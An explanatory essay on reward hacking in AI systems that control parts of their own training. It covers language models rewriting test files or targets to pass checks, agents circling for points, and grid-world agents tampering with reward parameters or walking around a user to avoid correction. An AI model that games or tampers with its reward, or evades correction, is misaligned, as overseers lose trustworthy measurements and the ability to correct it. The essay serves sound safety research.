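# Reward hacking in AI systems that can change their own objectives and training: why it may be hard to avoid

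## Reward, and the parts of its own learning that an agent can reach

Reward hacking occurs when a learning system earns a high reward in a way that does not serve the task its designers intended. The reward is a numerical score for the system's behaviour, and training pushes the system to increase it. Researchers have seen reward hacking for years in game-playing programs, and more recently in language models that write code. It can take another form in self-directed learners, which are systems with some control over their own training. Such a system may choose the problems it practises on, write the tests that mark its answers, adjust its reward function or rewrite parts of its own program. Designers give it this control so that it can improve with less human work, but the system can also use it to raise its score without improving.

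*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed reward hacking among five practical research problems and so brought it into mainstream machine learning.

### How reward changes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a score called a reward, and the action helps determine the next state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. Training aims to find a policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, which is the total reward over an episode, averaged over the randomness in the world and in the policy.

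*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example in which an agent walks around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. At every step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The state is the position of everything on the grid, and each action is a step in one direction. In a ten-step episode, a diamond that reaches the goal area at step five earns one point per step from then on, for a total of six, while one that arrives at step eight earns three. Walking around to the far side of a diamond earns nothing at the time, but it can still be part of the best policy, which maximizes total reward over the episode.

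For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds another piece of text. The reward often comes only at the end, for example as the share of tests that a finished program passes.

Group Relative Policy Optimization is one current method for using rewards to change a model's behaviour. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train models that write programs and tests. The model produces several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's "advantage". Training then makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the text of answers with a negative advantage less probable.

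Suppose two of eight answers get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successes have an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. The calculation uses only the rewards, so if one successful program solves the problem and the other passes because it switched off the test, both have the same advantage, and training makes both more likely.

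### The score received and the score intended

Everitt and colleagues distinguish the observed reward, which the agent actually receives, from the intended reward, which it would receive if the score perfectly matched what the designers wanted. The intended reward is usually impossible or impractical to compute, so training has to use the observed one.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task in which both the observed reward and the intended reward are easy to compute. The model plays an arithmetic game in which it must combine some numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 can make 26 as 3 × 7 + 5. The model receives two files and can write to both. The file solution.py holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and test.py holds the check. The observed reward is 1 if test.py reports a pass, and the intended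 reward is 1 if the expression really solves the original problem. A run counts as reward hacking when the observed reward is 1 and the intended reward is 0. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same task and measures the gap by running the model's solution twice, once against the test file the model handed back and once against the original.

Designers can sometimes measure what they want but still cannot train an agent on it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game whose goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect that event, but learners achieve it so rarely that rewarding it alone teaches them nothing. Researchers commonly train on the game's points instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents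 stayed in the early levels and killed monsters. Even careful designers can therefore end up with a gap between observed and intended reward, because they need a reward that agents receive often enough to learn from.

### Where the number comes from

The reward process is everything that produces the observed reward. Everitt and colleagues say it typically includes a mechanism that collects information about the world and a reward function, usually a computer program, that turns the information into a number. It often also includes a way for people to update the reward function through feedback, since good reward functions are hard to write by hand. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) adds the machine register that holds the final number. All of these parts are physically implemented. Amodei and colleagues observe that even the score in a board game needs a sensor or a set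 of transistors to compute it, and that an agent that can act broadly enough could in principle reach them.

An agent could exploit each part in a different way. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score by interfering with the reward function or its output. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers that a fault in its GPS receiver can make it appear to be at its destination, and so stops driving. The car's reward function is intact, but its input is false. In another of their examples, an agent interferes with the feedback. It gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs one of its own, which replaces its reward function with a version that always gives the maximum reward.

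In the textbook arrangement the designers fix everything else. A self-directed learner can reach two more parts.

An agent can change its tasks and data, which determine where the reward function is applied, and this alone can change its score. A learner that solves 90 percent of easy problems and 30 percent of hard ones averages 60 percent on an even mixture. By picking only easy problems, it can raise its average to 90 percent without any change in its skill or the reward function. Similarly, Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and makes messes in order to clean them.

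The other part is the learner's own code. Everitt and colleagues trace the tampering problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who may have been the first to encounter it while designing "Gödel machines", agents that can change any part of their own source code. An agent that can change its code may also be able to reach most of the other parts of its learning, because the code calls the reward function, supplies its inputs and stores its output. Whether the agent would gain by using that access depends on how it evaluates the future. Working this out requires a formal model of a reward function that can change.

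### Gaming and tampering

Reward hacking includes reward gaming, which exploits a flaw in the reward process without changing it, and reward tampering, which changes the process. An older word for tampering is "wireheading", a science fiction term inspired by experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner ran in the 1950s. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts how a rat in those experiments worked persistently to trigger electrical stimulation of its own brain.

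Not every change to the process is tampering. People expect reward functions to change as feedback comes in, and a robot changes what its camera sees whenever it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering in terms of the designers' assumptions. Designers rely on certain conditions to make the reward function match, or come to match, the one they intend. For example, they may assume that the agent will not alter the source code or interfere with the feedback. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail. It tampers with the input if it changes the relation between the world and the reward function's input beyond the range the designers meant to allow, as a robot would by holding a picture in front of its camera, but not by turning its head.

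They accept the awkward consequence that nobody can tell from a list of states, actions and rewards alone whether tampering took place. Someone also has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and which conditions the designers relied on.

Writers use these terms inconsistently. Dharna and colleagues use "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking in general, while many writers use it only for gaming. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming. If the inputs are part of the reward process, as Everitt and colleagues say they are, then feeding it false inputs is better classed as tampering.

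The distinction between gaming and tampering matters because they need different fixes. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, developers can address gaming by making the reward function more accurate, but to address tampering they may have to strengthen the software, hardware and feedback channel around the reward function.

### A boat, a test file and some easy tests

The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. This is gaming, because the points counter worked as its programmers had built it and received no false input.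 Dharna and colleagues add that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the layout had been slightly different or had no lagoon. Whether a reward function has a flaw worth exploiting depends on the environment, so inspecting the function alone would not have been enough to find this one.

An agent that edits the test file used to score it is tampering, and the arithmetic task with the two files is a clear example. The instructions in *Right in the Right Way* explicitly tell the model to return test.py unchanged. One model that Khalifa and colleagues trained broke this rule almost every time it hacked, by rewriting the check so that it always passed. In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* called the known examples of tampering "somewhat contrived", but by 2025, as Khalifa and colleagues note, researchers had documented this kind of manipulation in the environments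 that companies use to train their production models.

Published categories differ on whether rewriting tests belongs with reward tampering. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that merges eleven public datasets, classifies "test modification" as evaluation gaming but overwriting a grading function as reward tampering. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) puts test rewriting and reward tampering in the same group. When the test file produces the reward, both acts change the reward process, so both are tampering under the definition above. Comparing rates of "tampering" across papers therefore requires checking which acts each paper counts.

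A smaller model in the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues left test.py alone and instead changed the target number in solution.py to one it could reach. The check then ran as written, but on a problem the model had substituted for the original. This is still tampering, now with the input, and it is still easy to establish because anyone can compare the new target with the original.

One model might write both programs and the tests for them, and earn reward when its programs pass. Wang and colleagues argue that if such a model can see the program while it writes the tests, it will write trivial ones, because the reward for passing code makes up for the penalty on weak testing. For a program that should sort lists, the tests might be an empty list and a list with one item, and a program that returns its input unchanged would pass both. Wang and colleagues therefore hide the program from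 the test writer in their own single-model comparison.

This hack can be classed as gaming or tampering, depending on which of two accurate descriptions of the reward process one uses. If the process is "run whatever tests the model writes and count the passes", it never changed, and the model gamed it by exploiting a weakness. If the process is "run these particular tests", the model tampered with it by writing a lax check where a strict one should have been, much as if it had edited test.py. The robot that makes its own messes is a simpler case because a mess is only a task and doesn't change the robot's reward function, whereas a test is both a task for the program and part of the program's reward function.

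Asking what the designers were counting on helps somewhat. They were counting on tests hard enough to expose a faulty program, and the model made that condition fail, which points towards tampering. But nobody specified how hard the tests had to be. Altering the check isn't itself evidence of tampering, because the model's job is to write tests, and even good tests alter the check. Easy tests also have a legitimate use early in training, when hard ones would fail every program and give no signal. A sensible exercise for a beginner therefore differs from a hack only in degree, and that difference shifts as the learner improves.

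The usual fixes also work poorly here. Locking the test file doesn't help when the model has to write it, and a more accurate reward would need an independent standard for a good test. Wang and colleagues supply one by running each test against a known correct solution. They also have a separate model write the tests and reward it more when programs fail. The opposed rewards probably matter more here than the separation. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot-control experiment with a method called PAIRED, in which one agent sets the conditions for two others and receives a reward based on the gap between their scores. Although all three agents were separate, the one setting the conditions made things easier for the agent whose success raised its own reward and harder for the other.

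## What a learner gains by choosing its own tasks, data and rewards

Designers could avoid the problem of lax, self-written tests by fixing all tasks, data and the reward function in advance. Many choose not to, because a system that controls some of its own learning can learn faster and sometimes ends up better at the task its designers care about. Some ways of doing this need much more access to the reward process than others. A learner can pick its next example without changing the reward function, but some of the larger gains come from giving it a different reward.

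### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* distinguishes a "tool AI", which only computes answers for people to act on, from an "agent AI", which takes actions itself. The usual argument for agents is economic, since a person who has to approve every step slows the process down. Branwen adds that agents will be better at learning, because the methods that choose actions in the world can also choose which examples to study, how long to compute and even what network design to use.

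Choosing its own data helps a learner because some examples are much more informative than others. An image classifier that trains on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat will learn to answer "dog" every time, and another photo of a dog won't help. In active learning, the learner asks for the labels it expects to learn most from. Branwen cites a theoretical result for a toy problem in which a learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels to bring the error down to ε if it receives random examples, but only on the order of log(1/ε) if it chooses them.

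A learner might need to find a hidden cutoff between 0 and 1, where every number below the cutoff is labeled "no" and every number above it "yes". With random numbers, locating the cutoff to within 0.001 takes roughly a thousand labels. A learner that picks the numbers needs only ten, because it can ask about 0.5, then about the midpoint of whichever half holds the cutoff, and so on, so that each label halves the remaining range.

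Some skills are almost impossible to learn from data that the learner had no part in gathering. Branwen gives the example of a robot arm learning to grip. A recording of random movements would probably contain no successful grips, because a grip takes a long and finely adjusted sequence of movements. An arm that tries its best guess and then improves on it can learn to grip. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves in Go, then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which took it into positions that its human games never contained.

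Branwen also offers a short proof that agents can't do worse than tools. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool, so it can match any tool and sometimes beat it. He concedes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and that training the extra flexibility takes more data and computation. But choice doesn't always matter most, since language models got much of their ability from predicting a huge, fixed body of text they did not choose.

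In all of these cases the learner picks the question and something outside it supplies the answer. A learner that asks about 0.5, for example, can't decide which side of the cutoff 0.5 is on. Choosing data this way leaves little room for reward hacking, as long as the designers score the learner on examples it didn't pick. The risk is greater when the choice itself affects the reward, as it did for the learner that picked only easy problems.

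### Novelty bonuses and the noisy TV

A learner that picks its own experience has to rank the options before it knows which will help. Animals seem to have a built-in preference for the unfamiliar. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review experiments in which hungry rats explored new spaces instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach them. They conclude that evolution made exploration rewarding in itself because it helped animals survive and reproduce.

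Designers can do something similar by adding a bonus for new experiences. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes several such bonuses. In 1990 Richard Sutton rewarded an agent for taking actions it hadn't tried recently, in case the world had changed. Schmidhuber rewarded agents for reducing the error of their own models of the environment.

A cruder bonus rewards surprise, measured as the agent's error in predicting what it will see next. A new corridor earns a large bonus at first, but the bonus disappears once the agent has learned what the corridor looks like, so the agent moves on. The scheme fails if the corridor contains a television showing random static, a case known as the "noisy TV" problem. Suppose the screen is black or white with equal probability at each step, coded as 0 or 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so a bonus equal to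 the squared error stays at 0.25 per step forever. An agent that maximizes this bonus will end up in front of the screen. This is reward gaming, and it works because the designers assumed that the agent can learn about anything that surprises it.

Rewarding the reduction in error gives the agent no bonus for watching the static, since the error there stays at 0.25. But if the bonus counts improvements and ignores setbacks, an agent with some control over its own memory could repeatedly forget the corridor and relearn it, collecting the bonus each time. Subtracting the setbacks prevents this, because the bonus for a full cycle of forgetting and relearning is then zero. Even so, the agent may make real, steady progress at predicting things that are irrelevant to its task.

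Sorg also tried the opposite, penalizing agents for visiting places that their models predicted badly. This can help an agent whose model is too simple for some parts of the world and leads it into poor decisions there. Such an agent would avoid the television, but also difficult places that a better learner could have mastered. So whether prediction error should earn a reward or a penalty depends on the agent's limitations.

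### A different reward for a limited agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed a general definition of the best internal reward for a given agent, and Sorg developed it as the "optimal reward problem". It separates two reward functions that designers normally treat as one. The objective reward measures what the designers want, and the internal reward is what the agent learns from. In slightly simplified notation, the problem is to find

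`R* = argmax over R in S of E[ U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]`

Here S is the set of candidate internal rewards, G(R) is the agent when it learns from candidate R, and M is the environment. The history h is everything that happens when G(R) acts in M, U(h) is the total objective reward over that history, and E is the average over chance. The selected reward is the candidate that produces the most objective reward, on average, over the agent's lifetime. If the objective reward is itself a candidate, the selected reward can't do worse than it on this measure.

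Singh and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's "fitness", which serves as the objective reward, goes up by one for each step on which it isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't directly add fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. They tried 3,240 internal rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry, so it penalized thirst by 0.04. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst, but the useful range was narrow. Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the agents rarely went thirsty but didn't eat often enough, which is reward hacking on a small scale.

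In Sorg's "Fish-or-Bait" experiment, an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each in objective reward, or carry them to a pond and catch fish, worth 1 each. It takes about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. For agents with lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best internal reward favoured worms and heavily penalized fish, reversing the designers' preference. These agents could have learned to fish, but they would have had too little time left to benefit from it. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best internal reward favoured fish and penalized eating worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait. Agents that kept the designers' ordering of fish and worms did not gain from fishing until their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

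These gains depend entirely on the agents' limitations. In another of Sorg's experiments, an agent hunted for worms in a small maze by planning a fixed number of steps ahead, and food was never more than eight steps away. A bonus for actions it hadn't tried recently could help agents that planned fewer than eight steps ahead, but not the others. An agent that can already find the best policy for the objective reward gains nothing from a different reward. As AI systems become more capable, special internal rewards will probably become less useful only for tasks that stay the same size, and people tend to give more capable systems harder tasks.

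In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the existing results "weak mitigation" of an agent's limits, meaning that better reward functions exist. Finding one can take a lot of computation, and Singh and colleagues used exhaustive search. Sorg developed an algorithm that adjusts the internal reward during a single lifetime, and in several environments it produced better agents than the objective reward did. An agent with this algorithm is self-directed in a fairly strong sense, because it edits its own reward function while it learns, but it judges each edit by the objective reward, which it doesn't edit.

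### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

It would be useful to know which edits are safe without having to run the agent through a lifetime with each of them. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, answered this for bonuses that designers add to an existing reward. Their method, potential-based shaping, starts with a function Φ that assigns a number to every state, such as a rough estimate of how close the state is to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

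`F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)`

where γ is a discount factor, a number of at most 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step it has to wait for them. The theorem guarantees that a bonus of this form leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were, whatever Φ is.

The proof relies on the potentials cancelling. When γ is 1, an agent that goes from s₀ through s₁ to s₂ collects Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), for a total of Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on the endpoints. When γ is below 1 and the interaction never ends, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so they can't change which policy is best. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) express the undiscounted case as a rule that the bonuses must sum to zero around any cycle of states.

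In a simple example, a boat moves around a circular track with checkpoints A, B, C and D, and can exit from D to the finish. The designers give a reward of 10 for finishing and subtract 0.1 for each move. To speed up learning, they might add a progress bonus of +1 for each arrival at D, which a boat that keeps circling would collect every lap. They might instead use a shaped bonus, with potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the four checkpoints and 4 at the finish. Each move forward then adds 1, but the move from D back to A subtracts 3, so the shaped bonus for a full lap is zero.

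| Route, starting at A | Designers' reward | With progress bonus | With shaped bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once (4 moves) | 9.6 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| One lap, then finish (8 moves) | 9.2 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| Ten laps, then finish (44 moves) | 5.6 | 16.6 | 9.6 |

With the progress bonus, each extra lap adds 0.6 to the total reward, so the learner always gets more by going round again before finishing. An extra lap reduces the total by 0.4 with the shaped bonus, as it does under the designers' own reward.

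The agent in CoastRunners circled for much the same reason. Sorg describes another case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent got a bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, and it rode in circles. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" of this kind to bonuses that weren't potential-based.

The theorem also has a converse. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, adding any bonus that isn't potential-based may lead to suboptimal policies unless more is known about the environment. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number is also safe, but no other edit is safe in every environment. A learner in an unfamiliar environment can therefore make these two kinds of edit freely, but has to test any others.

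The theorem guarantees that potential-based bonuses leave the best policy unchanged, but a limited agent may never find that policy. Sorg shows that for some agents and environments, even the best potential-based bonus falls short of the best internal reward. The short-lived Fish-or-Bait agents did well on a reward that turned them against fish. No potential-based bonus could do this permanently, because that would change which policy is optimal. Sorg also cites a 2003 result by Wiewiora that, for a large class of learners, adding a potential-based bonus has exactly the same effect as changing the agent's initial guesses about each state's value. For these learners, the safe edits amount to hints, which may not help much on a hard problem. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based bonuses sped up learning only marginally, although they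 were easier to tune than ordinary ones.

### Rewards that count a means as an end

A shaped bonus pays an agent for getting closer to a goal. Paying it at every step for being close is a different matter, and can go badly wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse reward functions that make this mistake. In their terms, a state's reward is what it is worth in itself, and its value reflects the rewards that an agent can expect from there onwards. A reward function "conflates" the two if, after rescaling, it equals

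`(1 − β) × reward + β × value`

for some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The number β is the degree of conflation.

The main example has three states. The agent starts in a common state worth 0, where each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε. Leaving takes it to an instrumental state worth −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal, which is worth a large amount M. From the goal, the agent drops back into the common state.

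Suppose M is 1,000 and ε is 1/100. A full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step, the best possible average. Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the instrumental state a reward of 50 because it leads to the goal. The circuit now earns about 10.3 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 50. An agent that maximizes the mistaken reward will stay there forever, and by the designers' true measure it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the degree of conflation, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that is best for the mixed reward earns −1 per step by the true measure.

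The theorem covers only this three-state world, but the paper identifies two features that make other environments vulnerable. The agent can't return often to states with high reward, but it can return often to states with high value and poor reward. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both features, because the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. An agent that learned from a reward model trained on human feedback stayed on the ladder's top rung indefinitely.

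Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Its reward model gives credit for getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute. This is an early step in treatment, and a cured patient stops coming, so the therapist could earn the most reward by having patients repeat that step forever. In another hypothetical case, people want an agent to shut down and its reward function gives credit for steps towards shutdown, so the agent stays on to keep taking them.

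This error can arise without tampering. A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The standard method assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, but they may also consider where the behaviour is heading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this, and the clips show single steps from the same starting state, then with enough data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The learned reward then fully conflates means with ends. A learner that keeps updating its reward function from such comparisons could therefore come to treat means as ends just by following its training procedure.

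Rewarding a means as if it were an end can still be useful. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found in the grid world included a penalty for thirst, even though water mattered there only as a means to eating. They could find the right size for the penalty because they tested every candidate reward against fitness.

### The standard behind the edit

Without fitness, nothing in that experiment would favour a thirst penalty of 0.04 over one ten times as large. Any learner that edits its own reward function needs some standard for telling good edits from bad ones. If it prefers edits that bring it more reward, the best edit is one that gives the maximum reward for everything. If it judges those edits with a second function that it can also edit, it needs a third to judge edits to the second, and adding more functions doesn't help as long as the learner can edit the last one.

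The regress stops at a standard that the learner can't change, but that standard may be wrong. Sorg sets this problem aside by assuming that designers know their own preferences, while acknowledging that in practice they often don't. A designer might reward a self-driving car for arriving and penalize it for crashing, and only later discover that it drives on the hard shoulder. If the objective reward has such a flaw, a search for the best internal reward will find the one that exploits it most effectively, so the learner can still game a standard that it can't tamper with.

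Human judgment can serve as the standard instead. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped its boat from circling, and David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed rewards that adapt to user feedback. But giving feedback requires some of the human work that designers hoped to avoid, and people get worse at judging as tasks become longer and harder.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, rank training methods on five levels by how much continuing human input they need. The levels range from people judging individual answers to what they describe as an idealized case, in which the model, its rewards, its tasks and its environments all develop together. They warn that in this case the parts may adapt to one another while performance by independent criteria stagnates or declines. For example, a system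 that invents problems and a system that solves them could converge on a kind of problem that suits both. The internal scores might look the same as they would during real improvement, so detecting the failure requires a held-out score.

### How choosing an environment can change a goal

Even a locked reward function may not keep a learner's goal fixed. Herd, Read and colleagues point out in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that a goal refers to things in the world, which the agent has to recognize using concepts it has learned. As those concepts change, so does the behaviour that the goal produces. They call this "representation drift", and give the example of someone who values pets, comes to think of cows as pets, and so begins to protect cows without changing their principle about pets.

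The experience a self-directed learner chooses shapes its concepts. Herd and colleagues warn that by selecting its environment, or even by directing its attention, an agent may come to represent the world so that its goals seem fulfilled when they aren't. An agent that values rabbits might spend its time among simulated ones, because they are easier to keep, until its concept of a rabbit includes them. Active learning may therefore be less safe than it seems, even when the learner chooses only the questions. If the reward function takes the learner's own concepts as input, choosing data can change what earns reward without anyone editing the function.

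Herd and colleagues argue that the obvious remedies for goal drift work against each other. People readily turn means into ends. They pursue money for what it can buy, for example, and then for its own sake. Designers could prevent this in an AI system by hard-wiring a few goals, but then everything would depend on how the system interprets those goals. Acquired ends offer some protection if its interpretation shifts. A Christian who loses their faith may go on helping the poor because they have come to value helping in its own right. But the same tendency can leave an agent pursuing a means that no longer serves its original purpose. Herd and colleagues reason from human psychology and thought experiments, so they don't indicate how quickly a trained system's goals would drift, or whether acquired ends or shifting interpretations would be the greater danger in practice.

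## When an agent gains by changing its reward function

An agent whose concepts never drift may still be able to edit its reward function. An edit that gives every outcome the maximum reward looks like an improvement if the agent judges it by the new function, but is a mistake by the old one.

Everitt and colleagues used this observation to work out which designs give an agent a reason to tamper. They wanted designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering. The alternative is to isolate or encrypt the reward process, but they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most such defences.

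### How to read a causal influence diagram

Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, a drawing of what an agent's choices can affect. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one shape to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

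An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and this would raise its reward. On the diagram, that thing must lie on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. For example, a delivery robot's choice of route affects its arrival time, which affects its reward, so the robot may have a reason to influence its arrival time. The weather also affects its arrival time, but no arrow runs from the robot's choice of route to the weather, so the robot has no reason to try to change it.

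A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. *MONA* (2025) applies the same criterion to a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. By this criterion, an ordinary agent may have a reason to influence every later state and reward. An agent trained with this method may have a reason to influence the state and rewards of the current step, but it has no reason to influence later ones.

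### One diamond, two rocks and a wrong reward function

In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the reward function never changes. Everitt and colleagues add an intended reward function, F*, and an implemented one, Fₜ, which can change from step to step. In state Sₜ, the agent observes the reward Fₜ(Sₜ), while the intended reward is F*(Sₜ). The next implemented function depends on the current one, the intended one, the state and the agent's action, so the model covers both the users' corrections and the agent's own edits.

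The diagram for this model contains two paths from the agent's first action to its next reward:

`A₁ → S₂ → R₂`

`A₁ → F₂ → R₂`

The agent can influence its reward by changing the world (the upper path) or by changing the function that scores the world (the lower path). Users benefit from the state of the world and rarely from the reward function itself, so designers want the agent to use only the upper path. A standard agent, which maximizes the reward it will observe, may use either path.

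The example is a version of the grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. There is one diamond and there are two rocks. At each step the observed reward is

`(diamond parameter × diamonds in goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in goal area)`

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid, which flips the parameter when the agent steps on it. The users want diamonds and no rocks, but the reward function starts with −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. A user stands in the agent's way and corrects both parameters if the agent crosses the user's square. Nothing prevents the agent from walking around the user or stepping on the parameter tiles, but the designers assume that it won't do either.

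Three outcomes matter. The table scores each of them per step, once everything is in place, by three different functions.

| What happens | In the goal area | Function then in force (observed reward) | Initial function | Intended function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes both parameters positive | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| The agent avoids the user and leaves the parameters alone | 2 rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
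| The user corrects the parameters | 1 diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A standard agent aims for the highest observed reward, so it makes both parameters positive and collects everything. It can do this by avoiding the user and flipping the diamond parameter, or by accepting the correction and then flipping the rock parameter back. Either way, it observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1.

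Everitt and colleagues claim only that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. An agent whose reward function already gave every state the maximum reward, for example, would gain nothing by tampering. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a stronger result from a stronger assumption. It assumes that the agent can rewire its reward to a fixed value higher than any genuine reward. The best policy is then to rewire whenever possible, whatever the agent believes about its environment. The proof relies mostly on this assumption, and how often it holds in practice depends on how far honest work falls short of the highest score the reward process can record.

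### Judging the future by the present reward function

The first remedy that Everitt and colleagues examine comes from the Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program described in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003). The program has one routine that solves ordinary problems and another that searches for proofs, and it can rewrite both. The search routine proposes a rewrite and tries to prove that making it now would bring more utility than leaving the program unchanged. Since the unchanged program would keep looking for other rewrites, the proof has to show that the rewrite is better than waiting for a later one. The proof uses the machine's current utility function, so the machine can replace that function only if the new one is provably better according to the current one.

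This rule doesn't protect the signals that feed the utility function, so tampering with them needs a separate remedy. In Schmidhuber's typical case, utility is the expected sum of the machine's future reward inputs. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the way to maximize this is to activate a pleasure centre over and over, as quickly as possible. A machine there might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, without breaking the rule.

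Everitt and colleagues call the general principle current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function. It is the same thing as current-reward optimization. A standard agent choosing an action at step k adds up the rewards that future functions will give to future states:

`Fₖ₊₁(Sₖ₊₁) + Fₖ₊₂(Sₖ₊₂) + …`

A current-reward agent applies its present function to all of them:

`Fₖ(Sₖ₊₁) + Fₖ(Sₖ₊₂) + …`

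Making every future reward function give higher rewards does not increase the second sum. But the agent repeats this calculation at each step with its current reward function, so its plans can change when the function does. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after its reward function is corrected, push them out again to make room for the diamond. This is called time inconsistency, and two kinds of current-reward agent treat it differently.

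A "TI-considering" agent takes its later changes of plan into account. In the grid, it compares the three outcomes using the initial reward function, which values rocks. If it avoids the user, it will later gather the two rocks, worth 2. If it makes both parameters positive, it will also gather the diamond, which lowers the total to 1. If the user corrects it, it will gather only the diamond, worth −1. So it walks around the user, leaves the parameters alone and gathers the rocks, for an observed reward of 2 and an intended reward of −2.

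That is the worst outcome in the table for the users, worse than the standard agent's. The agent never edits its reward function, but it still tampers with it by avoiding the user, which breaks the designers' condition. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, since a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. Here the design removes the agent's reason to inflate its reward but, as a side effect, leads it to preserve its goal. If the initial function had been right, the same tendency would have protected the users' wishes against accidents.

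A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions. It expects to gather two rocks whether or not it crosses the user's square, so it has no reason to make a detour. On its way to the rocks, it meets the user, receives the corrected function and gathers the diamond instead, for an observed and intended reward of 1 each. The agent can be corrected because it wrongly predicts that its reward function will stay the same.

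The agent is corrected partly because of the layout of the grid. A TI-ignoring agent neither avoids nor seeks correction, so if the user had stood in a far corner, the agent would have gone straight to the rocks and kept the wrong reward function.

Some standard algorithms may already behave in one of these ways. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will next take the action it currently rates highest, while Sarsa uses the action the agent really takes next. If something regularly changes what the agent does, only Sarsa's estimates come to reflect this. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some variants of Sarsa naturally TI-considering. But Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that one generalization of Sarsa eventually behaves the same way as Q-learning.

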